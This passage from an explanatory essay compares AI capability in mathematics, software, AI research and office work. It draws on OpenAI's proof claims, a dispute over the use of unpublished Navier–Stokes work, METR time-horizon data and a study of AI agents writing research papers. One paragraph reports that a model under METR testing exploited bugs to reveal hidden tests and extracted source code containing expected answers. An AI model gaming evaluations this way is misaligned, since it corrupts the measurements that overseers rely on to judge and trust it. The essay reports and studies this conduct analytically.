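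Results from a public model are easier to test in this way. In the days before OpenAI's release, Meta said its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Those mathematicians are co-authors of the resulting papers, so the model clearly had human help. Other people can still give it the same questions, though.

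The advisory group's involvement is not a verdict on the proofs. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that it described the release as solving "hundreds" of open questions without endorsing the findings. Martin Hairer, a member of the group, had warned that it would be naive to think AI companies won't try to fit whatever the group says into their publicity, according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*.

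### Did the Navier–Stokes proof use unpublished work?

An AI system can also get ideas from people who did not intend to help it. In September, Tristan Buckmaster claimed that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort had built on his work with Levent Alpöge before that work was public, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*. He also accused the company of pressuring him not to credit Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the allegation is that OpenAI accessed the two men's data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies the allegations.

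How much this would reduce the system's autonomy depends on what OpenAI knew:

| What OpenAI could have learned | What it would have given the agents |
| --- | --- |
| That somebody was close to solving a Millennium problem | A reason to try now, but no mathematics |
| That the problem was Navier–Stokes | Help with choosing the problem |
| Which method the two men were using | The most difficult decisions in the plan |
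| The contents of their drafts | Much of the proof itself |

OpenAI has acknowledged only that it had heard rumors. Its agents started on all the open Millennium problems, and on both possible answers to Navier–Stokes, as we would expect if the company had heard only a vague rumor. But this doesn't settle whether OpenAI knew more, because it later moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them new prompts. It says it based these changes on the agents' own progress. The prompts, the logs and the stored copy of the internet that the agents could read could show whether anything else influenced the move or the new prompts.

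Comparing the two proofs could help too. In First Proof, the referees could tell that systems had used Schwartz's paper because the systems had kept his labels. An unusual step or notation that appears in both the OpenAI proof and Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished drafts would be suspicious, especially if no published paper contains it. However, the two men had used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Related models could have suggested the same step to both sides, so a resemblance would not prove copying.

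The First Proof organizers took precautions against leaks in their second round. The mathematicians who wrote the problems could discuss them with an AI system only if the provider kept no data, and they agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. Most mathematicians who use AI in their daily research take no such precautions, so similar disputes are likely to recur.

In a September comment that Willison reprinted, Terence Tao worried that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions, because even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. That would damage the field and make an AI system's autonomy harder to judge. If researchers keep their ideas secret until they have a complete proof, there will be no public record to show whether an AI system had an idea first.

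## Whether the same limits hold in other knowledge work

In January 2026, Litt told Epoch AI that the biggest obstacle to autonomous mathematical research was the same as for automating anything else, which was that models couldn't do long tasks. No model could do a job that takes a person six months. He said that once models could complete software projects of that size, he wouldn't be surprised if they also started doing high-quality mathematics.

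After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI raised the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed for such a proof doesn't carry over far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. A model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, saw the proof differently, calling the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

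Litt and the newsletter could both be partly right. The same obstacles may stand in the way everywhere, while some of the ways around them, such as Lean, exist only in certain fields. This is a rough comparison:

| Obstacle | Mathematics | Software engineering | AI research | Office work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear rewards (what plays the part of the proof checker) | Lean, graders and referees | Compilers and tests, which cover only what somebody thought to test | Benchmark scores for narrow tasks, reviewers for the rest | Mostly the opinion of a manager or client |
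| Long-term planning (how long a project runs) | Months or years | Hours for a small fix, years for a product | Months for a paper | Minutes to years, often with waits for other people |
| Long context | Definitions, lemmas and papers, nearly all written down | The code, plus unwritten reasons for how it works | Code, papers and the results of many experiments | Emails, meetings and unwritten agreements |
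| Consistency | One false lemma can void a proof | A bug may break one feature, and programmers can fix it later | A badly chosen dataset can undermine every conclusion | Contradictions may go unnoticed for a long time |
| Lack of training data (what records exist) | Papers, with few failed attempts | Public code with revision histories and bug reports | Papers and code, with few failed experiments | Mostly private files |

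Software looks at least as favorable as mathematics in most of these rows. Revision histories preserve some of the dead ends that mathematicians leave out of their papers. Software's main disadvantage is that passing tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than having a proof accepted by Lean. If AI systems really are further ahead in mathematics than in software, the difference in checkers is a plausible explanation.

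### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of the tasks AI models can handle by how long those tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six independent times on every task and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

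The task times come from people who start with almost no background, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The times therefore don't show how much work agents could take over from an experienced employee. They also don't show how long an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's data file gave these values in early October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

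| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. Its 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the constant failure rate that Ord first proposed would make it about a third.

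Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model on the chart at that point, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long.

Cheating has also become a serious problem in measuring time horizons. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs to reveal hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A model that proves theorems in Lean has far less room for this kind of cheating, as long as it can't change the theorem statement.

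The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. However, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

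*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, though this result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the staff would call a colleague's proposal useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither designing evaluations nor scoring arguments has anything like a proof checker.

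### Agents with unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more realistic test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data in a table have drifted away from the kind of data a model was built for. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

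They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had handled the engineering well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

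The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents gave them up after small tests, often on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time before the original deadline, about 110 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

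This resembles the unstable proof plans that An and colleagues described, but it is harder to know when to give up in AI research, because a failed experiment may only mean that the dataset was too small, whereas a counterexample disproves a lemma.

Some of the other failures also fit Litt's list. During the run, the agents forgot explicit instructions, including the nine-page limit, probably in part because the scaffold kept compressing their context. They also couldn't tell what would count as a good result. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the project. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such a reviewer could be useful for training if it can recognize good research. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have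 accepted a good one.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways when the second question was repeated with it in OpenAI's own scaffold. It did find a real dataset in which the data had drifted, which was a significant improvement.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. According to a disclosure in the study, some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon enter runaway self-improvement. The agents also had to hand in a paper and, unlike Aletheia, couldn't report failure. Anthropic had limited its stronger model, Fable 5, on this kind of work, so the study doesn't show what the best models of the time could do.

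### AI at work inside the companies

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Because this figure excludes failures, agents completed an even smaller share of all attempted tasks alone. If 80% of such tasks succeeded, for example, agents completed fewer than 40% of all such tasks without help. However, the interventions could have ranged from suggesting a new idea to supplying a missing password.

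In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is far messier than METR's tasks, and that agents can handle only much shorter pieces of it. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

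The evidence from Anthropic looks more favorable to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but mainly to people using it as a research assistant while remaining in control. Staff who used the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and describes the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year.

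Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But the findings suggest that AI can speed up a field considerably while people still direct the work.

Office work is further from all of these measurements. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at different levels. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a horizon measured on software is a poor guide to how long a task an agent could handle in, say, human resources.

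### Is mathematics ahead?

The First Proof test is the closest mathematical counterpart to the study of AI research by Kirgis and colleagues. Both used unpublished questions and expert graders. In First Proof's controlled run, the best system solved about six of ten problems within 24 hours. In the AI research study, the agents failed both questions after six days. Agents with a 60% success rate would fail two questions in a row 16% of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of a difference. Combined with the famous proofs and METR's results on judgment, it makes it likely that AI systems are more capable in mathematics than in open-ended AI research.

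It's harder to say whether mathematics is ahead of software, because the usual evidence compares a famous proof, which has to succeed only once, with METR's measure of how often agents succeed. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, or treat a search as one long task if many agents could easily divide it. So finding a proof with 10,000 agents doesn't automatically count as a long task, even if it would have taken a mathematician years.

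A record can matter so much because checking is easy. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries. If a program can identify a success, the failed tries use only computing time, whereas in an office somebody would have to read all 20 reports.

AI research provides some of the best evidence for this explanation, because the field contains both kinds of task. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as how fast a small language model trains, but agents failed on open-ended questions in the same field. A fixed score also defines the question exactly, however, so easy checking may not be the only reason agents do better with one.

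**Self-contained problems** are a weaker explanation. A conjecture usually fits on a page and can be understood without asking a colleague. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, which supports this explanation, although those tasks also tend to be harder to score. But agents can fail even when a problem is fairly self-contained. In the NeurIPS experiment they had the question, the tools and the whole web, and the graders mostly objected to their choice of experiments and their reasoning. Agents can also manage some messy tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had earlier found that a similar agent could build and release an iPhone app by itself, which takes plenty of interaction with the outside world.

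Large sums of money clearly helped with some famous problems. By NPR's estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof cost 2,000 to 3,300 times as much as the $3,000 that each NeurIPS agent could spend on its model. But most of OpenAI's October results took only a few hours of computation each, so money can't explain the results in mathematics as a whole. The two Opus agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The money explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol better, because it used up its budget in just over two days and had only begun to scale up a candidate solution when most of the money was gone. A company could also pay for a thousand attempts at a research paper, but choosing the best one would again depend on checking.

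### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could repeat the NeurIPS experiment and change one thing at a time, with the same model throughout:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Give the agent a reliable automatic score for its progress, without rewording the question | Much better papers would point to checking |
| Write down what the original authors had learned about the data and tools, without hinting at the answer | Much better papers would point to missing context |
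| Raise the budget from $3,000 to $300,000, but grade only one final paper | Much better papers would point to money |

Experts should grade the papers without knowing which version of the experiment produced them, and two questions would be far too few.

The table leaves out another difference. A First Proof problem is an exact statement to prove, while the NeurIPS agents had to decide what to claim. A mathematical version of their task would give an agent an area, such as the eigenweights that Aletheia worked on, and ask for a paper worth publishing. If agents also failed at this by settling early for a dull result, the gap between the fields would have less to do with mathematics than with who makes the question precise. That would support Litt's view that the obstacles aren't special to mathematics.

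None of these experiments would show how much of the benefit of checking comes during training. An AI company could find out by giving one of two copies of a model extra RL on proofs and having experts compare the two copies' work on contracts, budgets and project plans. A large improvement would mean that skill in mathematics carries over to work without a checker.
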